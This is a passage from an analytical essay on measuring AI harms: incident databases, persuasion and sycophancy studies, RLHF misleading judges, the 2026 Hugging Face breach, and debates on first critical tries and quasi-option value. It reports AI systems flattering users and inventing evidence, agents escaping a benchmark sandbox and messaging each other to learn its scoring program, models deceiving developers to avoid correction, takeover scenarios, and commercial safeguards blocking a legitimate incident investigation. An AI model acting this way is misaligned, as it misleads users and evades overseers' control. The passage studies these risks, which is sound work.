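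Signs of actual distortion were rarer. Opus 4.5 found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude agreed that people were plotting against them. Others had sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and later said the words weren't theirs.

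These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't return to tell it. Most of the users with distorted beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to complain. Opus 4.5 found no cases in which a user had adopted a chatbot's value judgment, but Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that there were none.

The grading may also be off in either direction. Opus 4.5 was within one level of a human grader more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level is enough to turn a moderate case into a severe one. The narrow margin on the belief figure (0.045–0.052%) accounts for sampling error but not for the grader's mistakes. The screening step also missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations.

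A complaints system would have missed much of this. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average. This isn't surprising, since Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by being sycophantic, telling them what they wanted to hear. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed, so it's unclear whether Claude got worse.

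### The public record

Anyone without access to these logs has to rely on incident databases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The OECD's monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined these two databases with a third, screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026.

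The totals differ so much partly because the databases count different things. The OECD's database includes hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm, and its November entries include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Norwegian limits on new data centres. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, so it can't replace a measure of harm per use.

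A database also reflects what its editors have been working on. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the roundup, says reports about a Kosovan election led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

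It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and one for a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether harm that one model does to many people should count once or many times. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, also gives a whole malware campaign one record regardless of the number of victims. It states that its counts "track who publishes" and do not estimate how common failures are.

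Most harms probably never reach a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, realize that AI played a part, make a record and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, only 1 in 64 would reach the database.

Some harms are much less likely to be reported than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a distinct event that anyone could report. The same is true of any standing condition, meaning a continuing, mostly low-level harm across a large population. This is a problem for laws that require companies to report single events.

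Companies do little to fill the gaps. Of the 1,901 cases that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with companies' filings with the US financial regulator, the companies had reported fewer than 2%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, adds that incidents may get less news coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that this probably outweighs the effect of growing public attention. If so, recorded incidents could level off while harms kept rising.

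Drug regulators have had a similar problem for decades. Doctors and patients report only a minority of suspected side effects, and they tend to report more when a drug is new or in the news. Regulators can still detect possible harms by comparing proportions. If 5% of the reports on one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of the reports on all other drugs, the ratio is 5, which is a reason to investigate even though nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

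Analysts could compare chatbots in the same way, but a famous lawsuit against one company would distort the ratio. Even without that distortion, the ratio can only prompt an investigation and doesn't give a harm rate. To measure a drug's harm rate, researchers run clinical trials, in which they follow everybody who took the drug and a comparison group who didn't, or they link prescriptions to medical records. Chatbots don't need a clinical trial before release, and the closest equivalent to prescription records is the companies' logs.

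### Who has the denominators

When people use a chatbot through a company's website or app, the company has the denominator. OpenAI knows how many conversations people have with ChatGPT, while Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the relevant denominators from company announcements and web-traffic data. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calls access to audit data from the organizations that deploy AI systems the most direct way to get denominators in any field.

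The limit here is access to the logs, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to work out how its neural network produced a reply in order to count the bad ones. O'Neil's argument therefore holds for chatbots as well as for lenders. An outside auditor with the same logs could repeat the study by Sharma and colleagues using a grader that Anthropic didn't build, and a regulator could put the same question to every company. Conversations about suicide are extremely private, which is a serious objection to handing them over. But Sharma and colleagues worked mainly from automated ratings and summaries, and an auditor could do the same inside the company.

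Researchers could not count injuries from the logs alone, because people get hurt after they close the chat window. They would need to follow a sample of users over time or link the logs to hospital and coroners' records. This would be slow, expensive and legally difficult, but they wouldn't need to understand how the model works.

For some uses, such as cybercrime and open-weight models run on private machines, nobody has a count of total use, so better access to company records would not help calculate a rate of harm.

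Human understanding does limit the count when someone has to decide what was harmful. Nobody can read 1.5 million conversations, so Sharma and colleagues had to rely on a model's ratings. Even experienced clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of replies. Suppose a woman leaves her husband after a chatbot tells her that he is abusive. Whether she was harmed depends on what he is like and what she would have chosen otherwise, and an auditor might not learn either from reading the whole conversation.

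## Harms that people cannot see or trace

Someone misled by a chatbot may not know it, whereas someone refused a mortgage at least knows about the refusal. If AI systems become more persuasive, fewer of the people they mislead may notice. If they also act on their own for longer, investigators may find it harder to identify which system caused a harm. Measuring outcomes would then become less effective as AI improved, and more complete records would only partly compensate.

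### What people notice when a chatbot misleads them

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The software paired people at random with a human or an AI and didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

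The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat them, along with every other group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
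|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching took eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

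In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they said more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

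People were also very bad at telling when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up". People's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An auditor would therefore learn very little from a survey that asked users whether a chatbot had misled them.

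None of this shows that AI harmed anyone. Some of the people who changed their minds may have ended up with better opinions, and giving 21p to a children's charity is not a harm. The researchers told the AI to persuade, and the participants had signed up for paid surveys. The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

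The study also shows how measuring outcomes can detect an effect that participants could not see. A person who changed her mind can't know whether she would have done so anyway. Among people who had opposed a proposal, the AI converted about 16 more in every 100 than the human persuaders did. Nobody could identify those 16, but the researchers could still measure the difference because they had assigned people at random.

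Users can easily notice some harms, such as a message they sent being badly received, but a false belief is harder to notice. In the feedback data that Sharma and colleagues examined, conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief got more thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which a user had apparently acted against their own values got far fewer, largely because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify them.

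### When the measure is approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users. The updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that each looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

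Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update, and the automated test results were also good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

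OpenAI finished rolling out a ChatGPT update on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Complaints about the model's tone had revealed the problem (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). Most harms take far longer to notice and correct. But this tone was hard to miss, and a model that flattered users more subtly might have stayed in use for much longer. The number of complaints about tone also doesn't measure how many people acted on an impulse that ChatGPT had encouraged.

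OpenAI could have caught the problem without understanding its model any better. Its staff had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, and sycophancy can be measured. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared the replies of 11 models with those of humans and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Measuring the quality of advice by how much people like it will therefore tend to reward flattery.

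An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training on approval also makes mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Usually, a second program, called a reward model, learns to imitate the ratings and scores the answers during training.

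Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long story, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Human judges then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, or ten minutes for a program. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could count how often the judges accepted a wrong one:

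| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. They had learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers and to write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests the judges ran.

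These results are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before showing them to the model in training. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the stories at all. Under these conditions, the model could learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly.

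Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that had it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was learning to mislead. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it still didn't gain approval by becoming less accurate. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They retested only one of the three set-ups, in simulation and without human judges. They accept that training on users' feedback has made real products misleading.

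The 2024 experiment still shows that hurried judges accept many wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound convincing. It is less clear how often normal training produces such a model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common on one of its benchmarks. But Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. Picking the answers that the reward model scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

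Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on the models trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing.

In all these studies, the researchers noticed what the users or judges had missed because they could check the models' output against something other than approval. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, Hackenburg and colleagues had a fact-checking program, and the sycophancy researchers had replies from humans. More capable systems could cause harms that are harder to detect this way. If a model writes a proof or a medical plan that no available expert can check, investigators have no answer key. They can wait to see whether patients treated under the plan recover, but by then the patients have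 already taken the risk.

### Losses that happen to everyone at once

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that society could lose control of its future without any single disaster. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that people can measure. It is easier to measure whether a system persuaded someone than whether it helped her find the truth, and easier to measure how much crime is reported than how much occurs. As systems get better at pursuing measurable goals, he expects those goals to diverge from what people wanted.

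Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 600 of them. The town hires an AI system to reduce reported burglaries, and the system makes the reporting form longer. The next year there are 1,100 burglaries, but residents report only 440 of them. Reported burglaries have fallen by 27%, even though actual burglaries have risen by 10%.

Because of this problem, several governments survey households about crime instead of relying on police reports. Christiano worries that the survey results would then become the target, and that a capable enough system would find ways to improve them without reducing crime. People could keep inventing better measures for a long time, but each time they would have to notice that the old one had stopped working.

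*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies a similar argument to whole societies. As AI systems do more of the work and produce more of the culture, people lose their roles in the economy and other institutions, and so lose much of their ability to keep those institutions working in their interest. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe even if AI improves only in small steps and no system is openly hostile.

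Standard statistics might not show people losing their say in what the economy produces, because national income could rise and prices could fall at the same time. The loss would also be ongoing and have no comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure persuasion because they could compare participants with others who had talked about something else. If every country adopts AI at about the same time, researchers will have no similar group to use. If countries adopt it at different speeds, researchers could compare them, though the countries would also differ in many other ways.

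*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because people who lose their jobs and influence can still strike, sue or, for a while, elect somebody who promises to stop it.

People can also give up a role without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has lost the skill of navigating by the stars but still gets where she wants to go with GPS. A society that left its tax returns and bus timetables to AI might be in much the same position. It would be worse off if it could no longer reverse that decision.

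People who fear gradual disempowerment ought to say what they would expect to see, because a harm that no statistic could show would be impossible to disprove. They could measure the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of official decisions that a person reads before they take effect, and how often governments do what most voters want. But wages can fall as a share of income for reasons unrelated to AI, and people would disagree about how far a number has to move before it counts as harm.

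### Tracing the agent incidents of 2026

A break-in has a date and a victim, so it should be easier to measure than a slow loss of influence. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company itself noticed the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what it could and couldn't find out.

The agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. A language model that the company uses to sort its security alerts flagged the break-in. Hugging Face then used other AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. In hours, rather than the days the company would normally have expected, these agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity.

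When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it knew a great deal about what had happened to its servers, but not which model had powered the agents or whose they were. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. OpenAI found the same day that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A week later, Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark, and that no human had directed the attack.

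Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in four days before the developer identified the agents as its own. Hugging Face could reconstruct the damage from its own log, but it relied on the developer, which had been running the agents, to identify them. Neither task required explaining how the neural network worked.

Hugging Face could not have learned from the damage to its servers why the agents did it. That took evidence about the agents' behaviour and reasoning, which METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

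Other incidents took much longer to surface. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August. Cases involving Anthropic's and Google's systems also came to light months afterward. Hugging Face may have been unusually well placed to detect the agents, because it is an AI company with automated monitoring and they were taking thousands of actions on its machines. An agent that logged in with one stolen password and copied one file would look much like an employee.

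Somebody eventually noticed even the slow cases. An average of the detection times would leave out undiscovered incidents and so make detection look faster than it is. Four cases are also too few to tell whether detection is getting harder.

More capable AI also helps investigators. Hugging Face used language models to find and analyse the attack. It first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. A company without the staff or hardware to do this would have taken longer to learn what the agents had done.

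A capable system might also alter or delete the records from which people work out how much harm it has done.

### Fraud and pollution are hidden too

People on the ethics side can reply that most of this problem is old. Victims of fraud often don't know they have been cheated, and people usually can't see nitrogen oxides in the air. Institutions still learned to detect both, usually without help from the people responsible.

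Bernard Madoff's clients were in a similar position to users who give a flattering chatbot a thumbs-up. For years he sent them statements showing steady gains from trades that had never taken place, and most of them were delighted. An investigator could have discovered this without understanding Madoff's supposed investment strategy, by asking the outside firms that should have handled the trades. US regulators received warnings and looked into him several times, but never made that check properly. The fraud came out in 2008, when clients asked for more money back than he had.

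Volkswagen's diesel cars are an even closer parallel. Their software detected when a car was in an emissions test and cut its pollution during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions without reading the software. They put measuring equipment on cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where Volkswagen's emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An internal check of the company's test results alone would not have revealed the problem.

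This reply is strong when a harm lasts a long time and leaves traces that the responsible party does not control. Road tests can catch a car rigged to cheat on emissions tests because outsiders can measure its exhaust. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a log on the victim's own machines, like the one Hugging Face had. For chatbots, a regulator could require randomized trials like those of Hackenburg and colleagues and have someone independent check the claims.

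These institutions were also slow. Volkswagen sold the cars in the United States for about six years before regulators announced what it had done, and Madoff's fraud lasted much longer. Meanwhile, the cars kept polluting and more clients handed Madoff their savings. Regulators could still take the cars off the road and recover some of the money.

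## Irreversible harm and learning from error

Regulators could take Volkswagen's cars off the road because the regulators, the company and most of the drivers were still there when the cheating came out. People can learn from a harm only under four conditions:

1. Somebody notices the harm.
2. Somebody is left who can act on it.
3. They correct the system before it fails again.
4. The next system resembles the last one closely enough for the lesson to apply.

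The Volkswagen case met all four, though slowly. People in AI safety object to relying on outcome measurement because the worst harms break at least one condition:

| Harm | Would somebody notice? | Could somebody act? | Would the correction come in time? | Would the lesson apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair mortgage refusals | Yes, with the right records | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| A pandemic that kills tens of millions | Yes, but perhaps not AI's part in it | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
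| Permanent loss of control | Perhaps not until too late | No | No | Nobody could use it |
| Extinction | Perhaps briefly | No | No | Nobody could use it |

In a permanent loss of control, AI systems would hold so much power that people could never take it back. People might survive and even understand exactly what went wrong, but they could not use that knowledge to correct the mistake.

A pandemic that killed tens of millions would leave plenty of people able to investigate it. Governments could then tighten the rules on DNA orders, and developers could withdraw the model that had helped the attacker. These steps might come too late, since nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, and a second attacker could use one while the first outbreak was still spreading. The lesson might also be out of date if developers had moved on to models with different abilities. But governments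 and scientists would still learn a great deal, as they have from earlier pandemics. The main reason not to wait for such a disaster is that millions of people would die, however much the survivors learned from it.

### Bostrom's argument against reacting

People learned to manage most dangers through repeated experience. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that wars, epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents had happened often enough to shape institutions and attitudes, while existential disasters had not happened at all. He called it "unworkable" to handle existential risks reactively, by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. People would have to foresee new threats and devote resources to preventing them before they hurt anyone.

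He distinguished terminal harms, which kill or permanently cripple their victims, from endurable ones. A genocide is terminal for the people it destroys, but the rest of humanity survives and can learn from it. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable for humanity, though not for many of the people caught in it. His argument against trial and error therefore applies to far fewer harms than the word "catastrophic" does.

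Bostrom allowed an exception for asteroid impacts, because scientists can use the smaller meteors that have hit the Earth to estimate how likely a larger impact is. This works because small and large impacts are the same kind of event. Bostrom thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. Much of the later argument about AI is over whether small failures of AI systems are the same kind of event as an existential one.

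When people have no precedent, they can sometimes rely on theory. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't set off bombs and count the results, so they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself. They found that it could not, but such a calculation may contain a mistake. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) explains that when an analysis puts the chance of a disaster extremely low, most of the remaining risk may come from errors in the analysis. Suppose, with invented figures, that physicists calculate a chance of one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if they have, the real risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure.

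O'Neil can tell auditors not to ask how an algorithm works because they have records of what it did. The physicists had no such records, but they could rely on well-tested nuclear physics. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory for predicting what a large neural network will do.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, made a similar argument about AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that developers have to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, on the "first critical try". This is the first time they run a system that would kill everybody if it were misaligned. He accepted that developers can gather many kinds of information beforehand from weaker systems. He also thought they would find out which ideas worked if they had a century and unlimited retries.

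Yudkowsky is pessimistic mainly because he doubts that lessons from weak AI systems would still apply to strong ones. Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope the training holds once it is strong. A weak system has no real opportunity to overpower its makers, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. A more capable system might also behave well only to avoid correction. Yudkowsky guesses that this kind of deception would appear about midway through the problems of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, about half of the problems would first appear in systems that might already be deceiving their developers. Researchers could try to produce the problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee every lethal one, reproduce it in a weak system and find a fix that still worked in a strong one.

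Some readers took Yudkowsky to mean that nobody can learn anything from experiments. In 2026 he rejected that reading and suggested "Irretrievability Problem" as a clearer name. His examples included two NASA missions to Mars.

NASA engineers could correct mistakes on the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update for the battery that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact. A developer who plans to correct an AI system after release also relies on the system continuing to accept corrections.

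NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The engineers knew the physics thoroughly and had experience from earlier missions and ground tests, but no test on Earth had reproduced the conditions that seem to have caused the loss. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted.

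Yudkowsky also compares tests on weak AI systems to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion. A dishonest borrower could repay the ten dollars and wait for a sum worth stealing.

These examples show that people can prepare seriously and still fail, but a single try doesn't always fail. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Maginot Line, the French border forts that failed to stop Germany's invasion in 1940. France had no chance to build a better line after the invasion, but Germany also had only one try at invading, and it succeeded.

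### What people can learn from earlier failures

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more ordinary example in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, because somebody who drank a deadly poison could not learn from the mistake. It is still safe, because bottled water almost never contains poison. People have also succeeded on the first try at very hard things, such as landing on the Moon. Carlsmith attributes this to practice in situations that were less dangerous but similar enough. Two months before the landing, for example, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

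In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects them to learn a lot from trial and error before then. Researchers can already study simple models of alignment failures, and can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Christiano also doubts that AI will make the sudden jump that Yudkowsky fears. Developers keep training systems as those systems grow more capable, so slightly weaker ones should exist before anyone builds one that could overpower humanity.

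Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, similarly argued in a comment on Christiano's essay that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch the deception and improve their methods. Marks also thinks that companies may have to solve some alignment problems to sell their products, since nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps behaving unsafely.

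Christiano is less confident about commercial pressure. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so their failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. He expects some of the biggest questions to require careful reasoning more than feedback from experience. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

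How many chances people get also depends on how AI systems could take over. If one system could do it alone, people might learn of its intentions only when it succeeded. Carlsmith contrasts this with a takeover in which many systems seize power separately over a long period. If two of them act six months apart, people have time to contain the first before dealing with the second. He thinks developers and governments should try to ensure that no system is strong enough to take over alone. It would be harder to prevent a group of systems from taking over, because people may need some AI systems to guard against others.

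Everyone in this argument agrees that people can learn something from smaller failures but could not learn from one that killed them all. They disagree about whether those lessons will be enough, and whether they will apply to systems that could take over. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Kraus (2025) doubts that there will be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. Without one, researchers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

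Researchers can test part of this now by using one model's failures to predict how the next model will fail, and recording how often they are right. If they were usually wrong, it would be reckless to rely on such lessons for a much bigger step. Usually accurate predictions would make Christiano's view look stronger, but they would leave the step to a model capable of taking over untested, because every model in the test would have been too weak to do so.

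### What survivors can conclude from surviving

Bostrom argues that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are unlikely to wipe humanity out in the next hundred years, because people have survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He doesn't extend the argument to new technologies, because people have no record of surviving them.

Even the record for natural dangers may be misleading. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 planets has a 50% chance of a certain disaster, which kills everybody on the planet 90% of the time. The disaster misses 500 planets and hits 500, and people survive on 50 of those it hits. People then remain on 550 planets, and 50 of these, or 9%, have the disaster in their history. Anyone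 who took 9% as the chance of the disaster would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the disaster always killed everybody, no remaining planet would have it in its history, whatever the true chance.

Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates in the way its proponents claim. One reason to doubt the bias is that survival is also evidence. Suppose that another 1,000 planets have only a 1% chance of the same disaster. A person who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on finds no disaster in its history. That alone is only weak evidence that her planet is safe, because it is true of 91% of the dangerous planets that still have people and 99.9% of the safe ones. But safe planets are also nearly twice as likely to have any people left. If she counts both facts, the odds shift by 990 to 500 towards a safe planet,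 the same shift as if she had ignored the anthropic shadow.

Philosophers disagree about when people may count their own existence as evidence. The disagreement matters less for AI than for asteroids because highly capable systems have existed for only a few years, and a few years without a disaster would be weak evidence even if it were unbiased.

### Deploying now or waiting

When people cannot risk a disaster in order to learn from it, they may still learn something by waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed this kind of choice for natural environments. Building on a valley may destroy its wilderness permanently, while waiting leaves the option to build later. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying such a decision quasi-option value.

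Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can deploy an AI system for two periods and earn 10 in each. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case deploying it causes a permanent loss of 150. The company can deploy now or wait until the second period:

- **Deploy now.** The company earns 20, with an expected loss of 15 (10% of 150). This is worth 5.
- **Wait, if somebody can discover the danger without deploying.** The company earns nothing in the first period. In the second, it deploys only if the system is safe, so it has a 90% chance of earning 10. This is worth 9.
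- **Wait, if nobody can discover the danger without deploying.** The company faces the same expected loss of 15 in the second period, with only 10 to earn. It does better not to deploy at all, so waiting is worth 0.

The company should therefore wait if it can learn about the danger without deploying, and deploy now if it cannot, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the value of information with the advantage of waiting. In this example, the quasi-option value is 9, the difference in value between waiting with information and waiting without it. The advantage of waiting over deploying is only 4, because waiting is worth 9 and deploying is worth 5. Unlike quasi-option value, the advantage of waiting can be negative. If deployment earned 20 per period, deploying now would be worth 25 and waiting 18, so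 the company should deploy despite the risk of an irreversible loss.

The example assumes a perfect test. If the test instead never rejects a safe system but misses half of the dangerous ones, waiting still leaves a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, which would earn 10 and lose 150. That reduces the value of waiting from 9 to 2, so deploying now is better. Waiting is better only if the test catches more than about 71% of dangerous systems. The case for waiting therefore depends on leading indicators and on evidence of how reliable they are.

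People can learn about some dangers without taking the risk. Fisher and Hanemann point out that biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing it, whereas an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. When people can learn only by going ahead, they have more reason to go ahead on a small scale.

For example, the company could offer its system to a tenth of its users in the first period and earn 1. If a dangerous system would then cause only a tenth of the loss, and the company stopped as soon as it found out, this trial would be worth 1 + 9 − 1.5 = 8.5, which is nearly as good as a perfect test. Hiring software is suited to trials like this, because a biased tool does less harm if fewer employers use it. But if a small trial could cause the whole loss, it would be worth 1 + 10 − 15 = −4. (The company can earn 10 in the second period even if the system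 is dangerous, because the whole loss has already happened.) A trial might be that dangerous if a single copy of the system could take over, or if a single user could get enough help from it to start a pandemic.

The result also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is more than 200, waiting is better than deploying even if nobody ever learns anything, and the company should never deploy. Extinction would be a far greater loss. Bostrom estimates that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. By that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

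Numbers that large can justify banning almost anything that might cause extinction, but also rushing ahead with almost anything that might prevent it, including an AI system that might help stop a pandemic. Choosing between a ban and rushing ahead still requires estimating the probabilities, and nobody can get those from a count of past extinctions.

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to freeze the status quo while they acquire new information. This makes sense if they will learn something. The OECD likewise says that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. It adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If delaying an AI system delays the discovery of a new drug, some patients may die waiting for the drug.

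### Slow adoption and resilience

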